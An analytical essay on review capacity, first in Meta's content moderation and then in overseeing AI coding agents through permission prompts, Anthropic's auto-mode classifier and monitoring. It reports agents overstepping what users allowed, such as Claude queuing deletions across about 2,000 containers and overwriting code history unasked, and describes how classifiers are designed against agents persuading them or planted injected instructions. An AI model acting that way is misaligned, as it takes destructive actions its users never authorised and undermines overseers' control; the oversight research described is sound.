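The lists also reflected possible harm to Meta. It gave its top severity rating to mistakes that might bring complaints to its chief executive or chief operating officer. Posts from the United States and Canada made up 42% of the reviews for listed users, although only 9% of Facebook's monthly users lived there, so those countries had about seven times as many reviews per user as the rest of the world. Revenue per person there was about 12 times as high as in the Asia-Pacific region.

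Journalists and human rights activists were also on the lists, but Meta had no systematic way of identifying them. The people who most needed protection from wrongful removal could therefore be competing with advertisers for the same reviewers, or waiting for whatever review time was left over.

### Clearing the backlog

The Board told Meta to match its review capacity to the number of posts it had identified as needing review, and not to shrink the queue by raising the ranker's threshold or having the algorithm select fewer posts. In effect, the Board wanted the need for review to determine staffing, as it would under a threshold set by risk.

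Meta accepted the recommendation in full. But it said in the same reply that letting the earlier decision stand after a certain time was a key way to avoid a backlog of algorithm-selected posts, and that it would consider doing the same for listed users when volumes surged. A time-out doesn't change the threshold, but a post that times out gets no more review than one the ranker never picked.

To measure success, the Board asked for data showing a smaller backlog and fewer days with a backlog, but Meta could improve both figures by letting more posts time out without review. A better test would be the share of selected posts that a person reviewed before the time limit.

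Meta cleared all the outstanding backlogs in its queues for listed users, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of the cases that entered in the first half of 2023, resolution took 96% less time than in the previous half-year. At that rate, a five-day wait would drop to about five hours.

This shows that Meta's size did not make the long waits unavoidable. It is less clear how Meta shortened them. More reviewers, fewer rounds of review and automatic time-outs could each produce the same improvement but affect the quality of decisions very differently. The remaining 10% of cases may also include the longest waits. The result applies to the listed users, who already had priority for review. The Board had suggested that specialists who could apply every rule and exception reserve some of their time for the algorithm's choices. Meta promised only to explore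 giving more reviewers the same powers.

### Reports that nobody reads

When a user reports somebody else's post, running out of time usually has the opposite effect:

| What is waiting | Time allowed | If nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| A listed user's post (2022) | No fixed limit | The post stays up |
| A post chosen by the ranker (2022) | Two to four days | Meta applies the original penalty |
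| A user's report (2023) | 48 hours | Meta closes the report and the post stays up |

The Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023) concerns a photograph of a Syrian activist with bruises on her face and body. The caption joked that her husband had beaten her over a spelling mistake and that she deserved it. A Facebook user in Iraq posted it in May 2021, and about 20,000 people saw it. In February 2023, another user reported it three times. No human reviewer looked at the post within 48 hours, so Meta closed the reports. Meta left the post up until the Board took up the case, then decided that the post broke its rules and removed it.

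The post was old and had not spread widely, so a ranking that favours fast-moving content would have put it low in the queue. Reporting it three times didn't get it a human review. Someone whose report is rejected may not know that nobody read it, because a report closed without review looks much the same to them as a reviewer's decision to leave the post up.

Meta has closed appeals in the same way. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) summarises a case in which a user reported an AI-generated nude image of an Indian public figure. Meta left it up, the user appealed, and Meta automatically closed the appeal after 48 hours without reviewing it. The Oversight Board warned in *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* that even a 48-hour wait can be harmful in such cases. A longer time limit would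 therefore not be enough. Meta could instead hide such images until someone reviews them, as it says it already does with some extremely severe posts in cross-check.

Automatic closure can also outlast the shortage that led to it. In 2020 Meta had fewer reviewers available because of the pandemic, so it began closing some reports and appeals automatically while keeping potentially high-risk ones open. The Oversight Board found that these policies were still in effect in May 2023, when Meta automatically closed a user's appeal about an Instagram post that denied facts about the Holocaust.

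Users had reported the Holocaust denial post six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports, either by classifying the post as acceptable or by closing the report. People reviewed the other two and also left the post up, so more reviewers would not have guaranteed its removal. Reviewers could label such posts only as hate speech, not as Holocaust denial, which made it harder for Meta to learn how often it misjudged them.

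According to Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post*, the company no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic shortage of reviewers and had changed the system's configuration. Its engineers had kept the internal "COVID-19" label because it was technically difficult to change. But Meta still used the technology to handle appeals, and told users that this was a standard decision. Meta had made an emergency measure part of its normal process. If the measure had had a fixed end date in 2020, someone would have had to decide whether keeping it was justified.

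### Lower thresholds after 7 October 2023

Meta can also reduce the need for reviewers by letting its software remove posts when the software is less certain. When violent and graphic posts surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its software needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza, in every language. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* lists hate speech, incitement and bullying among the policies affected, and the Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* adds graphic violence.

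This is the upper of the two thresholds, so lowering it moves uncertain posts from human reviewers to software. Suppose Meta had lowered the required certainty from 95% to 80%. If the scores were accurate, between 5% and 20% of the newly removed posts would have been harmless.

At first, there was a good argument for lowering the removal threshold. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages, and people feared livestreamed executions. When leaving a harmful post up becomes more dangerous, the formula for a default supports removing posts at a lower probability of being harmful. But the Board noted that the lower threshold also helped where human review capacity was limited. The change could therefore reflect greater danger, too few reviewers, or both.

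In November a user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike at or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it, and Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers had rated the post very likely to break the rules. An appeal decided by similar software offers little protection against that software's mistakes. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Oversight Board selected the case. By then, the Board observed, posts from Gaza didn't pose the same problems as the first hostage videos, but on 11 December Meta still hadn't returned its removal thresholds to their earlier levels.

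The number of reviewers also affected whose posts Meta allowed. Meta at first removed all videos showing Hamas seizing the hostages. Around 20 October it began allowing them with a warning screen when people shared them for purposes such as condemning the attack or raising awareness. The exception initially covered only users on the cross-check lists, such as celebrities, because Meta was unsure it had enough human reviewers to extend it further. Until 16 November, Meta could still remove these videos when anyone else posted them, including the hostages' relatives.

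Meta reduced the damage by not issuing strikes when software removed copies of videos that its staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board approved, but withholding strikes didn't restore the removed posts. The Board also found that Meta should have changed the rule for hostage videos sooner. A company that requires less certainty to remove posts during an emergency could at least set a date for reviewing that change and check a sample of the extra removals.

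### Fewer removals, then fewer reviewers

In January 2025 Meta raised the threshold for automated removal, saying its software would need much greater confidence before taking a post down. It estimated that one or two of every ten recent removals might have been mistakes. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Automated searches would focus on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, while Meta would wait for someone to report less severe ones.

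Meta later said that mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Bullying and violent content became slightly more common on Facebook over the same period. That trade-off may be reasonable, but reviewing reports matters more when a company waits for them before acting. If a company stops looking for bullying and also closes unread reports of it after 48 hours, a victim may have no effective way to get a post removed.

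In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take on more enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). Meta also planned to rely less on outside contractors, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta aims to have AI do more than 90% of the review for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

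Replacing half of the human reviews with AI would free much time for appeals and for posts that would otherwise time out, but only if the reviewers keep their jobs. ifeng Tech's *Meta Reportedly Using AI to Replace Human Reviewers* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Financial Times, says that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and that people usually handle appeals. If Meta cuts its staff as fast as it cuts the number of human reviews, the remaining reviewers will have no more time for each case than before.

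In November several Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's push to moderate content with AI was going badly. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees also said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users found mistakes harder to correct.

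Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while decisions in a less common language get worse, and a system that makes fewer mistakes can still leave users with nobody to correct the rest. If the number of decisions grew by 15%, the total number of mistakes would also be about the same despite the 13% lower error rate.

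The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish some of the figures outsiders would need to check for a shortage of moderators. Twice a year, platforms must report on notices of illegal content, the typical time they take to act on them, users' complaints and how often they reversed their decisions. They must also report the accuracy of automated moderation and the number of human moderators for each official EU language. If the number of moderators for one language fell while reversals rose, the public could infer a likely shortage without waiting for the Oversight Board to ask about it.

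The reports are less useful for finding cases that nobody read. The Act doesn't require platforms to count separately the reports or appeals that timed out, or to disclose a history of changes to thresholds. Platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not rely solely on automation. Closing an appeal unread after 48 hours would be hard to reconcile with that rule. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's tools for reporting illegal content and appealing decisions broke the Act.

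### How posts differ from agent actions

A harmful post usually does more damage as more people see it, so removing a fast-spreading post after an hour can often still prevent much of the harm. Reviewing an AI agent's irreversible action an hour after it happens is too late to prevent the harm, so ranking the review queue by severity can't replace holding these actions until someone has checked them.

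Blocking an agent's action is also easier to justify than removing a person's post. A person whose post is removed loses a chance to speak, perhaps about something urgent, and may get a strike on their account. An agent has no comparable claim to run a command. Its user may lose time or money, which can be serious, but can often approve the action later or do the work themselves.

Users help platforms find moderation mistakes. Viewers report harmful posts, and authors often notice a wrongful removal the same day and appeal, even if nobody reads all the complaints. Few people see an AI agent change a file or copy a password, and the owner of a badly altered file may not open it for months. A company that oversees agents therefore has to search for more problems itself, including by checking actions that its software rated as safe.

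Platforms can also reuse a decision more safely than reviewers of AI agents can, because context matters less often. Once Meta's staff have judged a video, software can find identical copies and treat them the same way, although the hostage videos show that the purpose of a post can still matter. With an agent, approval to delete a "customers" table is a poor guide to the next case unless the software also checks which database the command will reach.

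## How reviewers' accuracy changes with the number of reviews

The examples so far assume that a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions they see, from their first review of the day to their fiftieth. If that rate falls as reviews add up, review capacity is not a fixed number such as 400 a day. A reviewer may be less likely to catch a harmful action in an extra review than in earlier ones, and the extra review may also make them less accurate on the others.

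### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of this with an AI agent. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

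The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a second model checks the action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

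Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Showing testers fewer prompts might have kept them near 17%, but that is still far below the 80% in the earlier examples.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic also gave no group sizes for the two figures. The overall 13.6% is more reliable, since chance would move it by only about two percentage points in a sample this large.

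How well the result applies to real work is less clear. The testers were not protecting their own code, and a developer might notice a command that would delete a month of their work. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want auto mode, its own product, to do well. The choice of commands probably matters more for the 89% than for the 13.6%, because subtler commands would have been harder for people too.

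A review that catches only 13.6% of bad actions can still be worth having if it is cheap. Suppose a person paid $40 an hour spends five seconds glancing at a prompt, which costs about 6 cents, and a bad action costs $10,000. The glance pays for itself when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 24,000. This ignores the interruption to the person's work. But a company that assumed that these glances catch 80% of bad actions would overestimate the harm they prevent about sixfold.

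### How people respond to a stream of prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most prompts are probably for harmless actions, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to read and object. But people can reject a plan just because they want something different, so this rate doesn't measure how well they would notice a dangerous step.

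Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts with standing permissions, which are rules that let the agent take a type of action without asking again. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files.

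Sixty-two percent had also either switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. More prompts can therefore lead to fewer reviews, because people who tire of them can turn them off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and linked 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed choice. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain anything, so even a well-rested reviewer can't tell from the prompt what the command will do.

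Standing permissions are also a poor guide to what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since these may reflect fatigue. For example, someone who refused a permission in the morning may click "don't ask again" for the same permission at the fiftieth prompt.

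People can turn off approval prompts and still oversee an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have moved from checking every step to watching the work as a whole, which could be a better use of attention, though an interruption comes too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

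In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people supervise an AI agent better when they get fewer prompts. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

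The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran when the agent asked, so automatic approval was not the main reason. The experiment doesn't rule out fatigue, because the two designs differed in several ways and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. But it shows that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people careful with the remaining ones.

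Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The tasks differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that overreach made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment, while Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. People tend to search less thoroughly when they rarely find anything. This modestly supports a higher threshold, since reviewers may stay more alert when more of the actions they see are dangerous.

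### When one more review does more harm than good

Turan modelled a reviewer who tires, using the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier. If ℓ is the number of reviews the person has done and C is the number they can do before tiring, the chance that they judge a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. After that, their chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

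Turan then varied the threshold. With a high threshold, the guard lets dangerous actions run without review. With a low one, it sends so many actions that the reviewer is tired when dangerous ones arrive. The safest setting lay between the two:

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the person reviews everything |
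|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These percentages are not a guide to setting a real threshold. Turan acknowledges that he assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to people. He also chose difficult actions and labelled them himself. By his labels, 83 of the 125 needed approval or should never have run, so reviewing 64% of them makes far more sense than it would in a real stream where perhaps one action in 2,000 is harmful.

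Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the beginning. The assumed relative decline is more realistic, since Turan's reviewer loses 80% of their accuracy over 40 reviews, and the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands fell by about 70% between the start of a session and the prompts after the fiftieth.

The result also depends on the order of the reviews, because in this model a review affects only the ones after it. If the reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, lowering the threshold would add work only at the end of the queue. The earlier reviews would be as good as before, and a tired reviewer would still catch 20% of the danger in the added ones, so reviewing everything would be the safest policy. Sending fewer actions to the reviewer helps when harmless actions come up before dangerous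 ones. This is common when an agent needs an answer to each prompt before it can continue, but a team that checks yesterday's log can sort it by risk first.

Where an extra review does tire the reviewer before other important ones, the company should include that cost in the threshold. An extra review is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c + (fall in d) × H,

where H is the total expected harm of the reviewer's other actions and the fall in d is the average drop in the chance of catching harm among them. Suppose a reviewer has 50 actions, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, so H is $5,000. A further action has a 0.4% chance of causing the same loss. Reviewing it costs $4 and prevents $32 of expected harm. If the extra work lowers the catch rate on the other 50 by one percentage point, however, $50 more harm gets through. The review is worth doing only if it lowers that rate by less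 than about 0.6 points.

This supports a higher threshold for the current staff, but it also makes hiring more valuable. A new reviewer who takes over ten of a tired colleague's fifty actions also helps the colleague review the other forty more accurately.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from FALCON, a system that decides which cases to send to a person, described in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). DeCCaF assumes that each person's accuracy stays the same up to their limit, whereas FALCON assumes that it rises during a short warm-up and then falls. In one example, a reviewer's accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% and then declines towards 70%. FALCON tracks how many cases the person has done, so it may send them a difficult image early in the session but leave a similar one to the AI later.

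With the same share of cases going to people, FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignored fatigue. The researchers simulated the human reviewers from their own curves, so this shows that a system can make good use of a fatigue pattern, but not how strong the pattern is in real people. The warm-up is a useful addition because it means a reviewer can also have too little to do. Mitchell and colleagues make a related point about longer periods, citing the "irony of automation", a 1983 observation that operators lose the skill to step in as a machine takes over more of their work. A reviewer who sees three actions a week may be badly out of practice, even if they aren't tired.

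### Radiologists and patent examiners

The best evidence against a general decline in accuracy comes from breast cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 specialists as they read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Only about 1% of the women had cancer. The rate at which the specialists found cancer did not fall over as many as 200 women without a 20-minute break.

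The specialists also raised fewer false alarms as they went on. They recalled 4.7% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.2% by the 200th woman, while the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. An earlier Norwegian study that the researchers discuss did find a small loss, with cancer detection about 5% lower over the first 100 cases, but the drop among Anthropic's testers was much larger.

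The specialists worked in unusually good conditions. They chose their own pace and breaks, and two of them read every woman's images independently. The screening programme found about 81% of the cancers that came to light within three years, so the 80% catch rate in the earlier examples is achievable with experts and a second reader. The specialists' only task was to look for cancer, whereas a developer answering a permission prompt is trying to finish something else. A company's dedicated reviewers may therefore maintain their accuracy much better than its users do.

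Unlike the specialists, patent examiners have an employer that nearly halves their time per application, through the promotions mentioned earlier. At the US patent office, the time allowed for an application in artificial intelligence falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications*, used 1.4 million applications to follow the same examiners through these promotions.

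As examiners' time fell by about half, their grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. They contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in each patent, a sign that they were searching less. They also objected less often that an invention was obvious, which takes especially long to establish. Owners were less likely to renew the resulting patents, so the extra patents were probably worth less.

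Besides cutting examiners' time, promotion brings other changes, including less supervision at the two highest steps. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where supervision didn't formally change. Among examiners who stayed at one grade for years, grant rates eventually fell again, which suggests they learned to work within the new limit. Reduced time is the most convincing explanation for the higher grant rates, although nobody checked whether each additional patent was invalid.

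Under the rules, an examiner who can't give a reason for refusing an application has to grant it, so rushed examiners mistakenly approve more applications. Permission prompts work in a similar way, since approving takes one click while refusing means working out what is wrong and what the agent should do instead.

### Twice as many code changes per reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where AI greatly increased reviewers' work. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the shared version. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the number per active developer had risen 2.09-fold.

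The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
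| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

When the number of pull requests tripled, the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers' capacity for detailed reviews hardly changed, and nearly all the extra pull requests were either approved quickly or not reviewed by a person. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total had tripled, the number of such pull requests rose about ninefold.

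These figures measure effort only roughly, because a reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, so reviewers weren't simply approving AI-written code without checking it. The thinner review affected all kinds of code.

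*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found less human review and fewer comments per thousand lines as signs of AI authorship increased. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a small number of very productive people may account for much of it.

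Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no rise in reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Developers who submitted AI-written changes did open more bug fixes in the week after a change, but they also opened more new features by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been more active overall rather than occupied with repairing mistakes.

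Reverts are a weak measure of what reviewers miss. The study measured the share of pull requests that were reverts, not the share that were later reverted. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so the share could fall even as the number grew. A lower share could mean that the code was better, or that fewer people were reading closely enough to find the changes that needed undoing.

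Rare, serious mistakes would barely affect the revert rate. Suppose 2% of pull requests are reverts, and the share with a severe hidden fault doubles from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even if developers found and reverted every one, reverts would rise only from 2% to 2.05%. The count also leaves out security holes that nobody has found and faults that developers repair without undoing the original change. The measure is even less useful for agent actions that nobody can undo.

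A planted test like Anthropic's measures misses directly, because the people running it know which items are dangerous. Airport security routinely adds simulated weapons to the X-ray images that screeners check. A company could test its own reviewers in the same way by planting harmless copies of dangerous commands at different points in the day. It could then learn how many reviews each person can do before their catch rate drops.

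## Giving the first review to an AI system

People get worse at spotting dangerous commands as prompts accumulate, while Claude Code's classifier keeps blocking them at the same rate. Automated checks also cost far less. If a check costs one cent and catches 83% of harmful actions, and a harmful action costs $10,000, the check is worth running whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 in 830,000. For a human review that costs $4, the threshold is 1 in 2,000. A company can therefore afford to have software check nearly every action and have people review the few that remain.

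The number of actions left for human review depends mostly on false alarms. The company with 80,000 agent actions a day has staff for 400 reviews. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, that makes 40 harmful actions a day. A classifier with the error rates that Anthropic first published for auto mode misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, so it would flag about 33 of the 40 harmful actions and 320 harmless ones. The staff could review all 353. About one in eleven would be harmful, which should also help keep reviewers alert.

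The other seven harmful actions each day would run without any person seeing them. A reviewer who sees only flagged actions can correct the software's false alarms but not its misses. The reviewers would also have little spare capacity. If activity grew 4.6-fold a year, flagged actions would pass 400 a day in about a month. The company could then hire more reviewers or make the classifier flag fewer actions. With the second choice, review capacity would again set the threshold, but inside the software.

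### How auto mode decides

Auto mode avoids most of this work by returning a blocked action to the agent instead of sending it to a person. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. A false alarm then usually leads to one more attempt by the agent, without involving a person. Anthropic reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

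An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had earlier built a prototype in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to the company's chat system for a person to review. At 80,000 actions a day, people would have to review about 8,000.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent is trying to carry out. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of earlier steps, such as the contents of web pages, because an attacker could plant instructions there. Including this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without it, if an agent tries to cancel a job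 that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

The classifier has to work out from these messages and commands what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does. It interprets consent narrowly, so a request to clean up some branches (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

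The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or credentials without a reason to trust them, and skipping the safeguards on shared systems. A few exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing software the project already lists. Companies can edit the rules and name the services they trust. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

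Auto mode also suspends any standing permission broad enough to let the agent run any program. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, which includes sending secrets to an outside address. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default. In one long session there, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units in which programs run) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person reading each command might also have stopped them, but only if they were still paying attention that far into the session.

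### Fewer false alarms, more misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a plain yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both together:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
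| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent pursues the user's goal further than the user allowed. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. This makes 17% the most relevant miss rate in the table. It is also the least certain, because with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest for a classifier to catch too.

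Adding the second stage is equivalent to raising a threshold. Among 10,000 actions, of which five are harmful, the second stage avoids about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through 0.5 more harmful actions on average, or roughly 1,600 wrongful blocks avoided for each extra miss. If a miss costs $10,000, the second stage is worth adding only when a wrongful block costs more than about $6. A single retry costs much less than that, so on these figures the first stage alone would look better. If only one action in 20,000 is harmful, the break-even cost of a wrongful block falls to about 64 cents, and the second stage is easier to justify.

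Frequent blocks also interrupt the user, who has to step back in after twenty in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. The company that makes the classifier has to decide how many misses to accept in return for fewer interruptions, and users can't see this tradeoff in their own sessions.

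In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the change's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The user could help here, because they know what they meant and could answer a specific question about it in seconds. Asking only when consent is doubtful would take far less of their time than asking about every command.

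Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning the classifier to known attacks. The 7% can't replace the 17% miss rate for overeager mistakes, because deliberate attacks are a different problem.

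In another test, Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read. None of the attacks on Anthropic's three newest models succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without any permission checks, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent, and the result shows little about how well the classifier works.

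### When the user comes back

Three blocks in a row also return a session to manual approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three unrelated harmless actions in a row would almost never all be blocked. When a session reaches this limit, the agent probably keeps trying something it shouldn't, or the task needs a permission the user never clearly gave. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, so far fewer should reach three in a row.

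These limits send suspicious sessions to a human, who may not check them carefully. Users approve 97% of ordinary prompts, and if they approve prompts after a handover as readily, the most suspicious sessions get the weakest check. The handover should therefore look like a warning and list what the agent tried to do. A company could also send these sessions to a dedicated reviewer.

The limits also count every block equally. Three blocked attempts to fetch a web page bring in the user, but a single blocked attempt to delete a live database may not. A limit based on expected harm would give the database attempt more weight, even if the agent then moved on to something safe.

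### Harm in flagged sessions

Tests with planted commands can't measure how much harm occurs in normal use, so Anthropic looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still opt-in. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database) that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

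The direction of the difference is believable, but the rates cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that allow it to use their data. Estimating the rates for all sessions also requires the share that the pipeline flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of auto-mode sessions and 0.3% of manual ones, for example, a million sessions of each kind would include 240 with serious harm in auto mode and 189 under manual approval. Manual approval would have the lower overall rate of serious harm whenever the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

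That could happen for harmless reasons. The agent stops less often in auto mode, so those sessions may contain more actions and more chances for something to look suspicious. If the pipeline also flags attempts that the classifier then blocked, sessions with those attempts add to the auto-mode total without adding any harm, which makes the 2.4% look better than it should.

The users and their tasks also differ between auto and manual sessions. An engineer at Gusto told Anthropic that he turns off auto mode and checks each step by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more work where a mistake counts as serious. Some of the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% would then come from users sensibly choosing manual review for riskier work.

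A model also did the grading. If it classifies danger in the same way as the classifier, it will miss some of the harm that the classifier let through but can still detect much of the harm that people carelessly approved. Random samples of all sessions in both modes, with people grading some of them, would be more convincing. For now, the comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode did no worse than manual approval, and weaker evidence that it more than halved serious harm.

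### OpenAI's four automated layers

Anthropic's classifier decides before each action runs. OpenAI's internal monitoring also watches long runs as they develop, and there are too many for people to read them all. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If each agent acted once a minute, they would produce 600,000 actions an hour.

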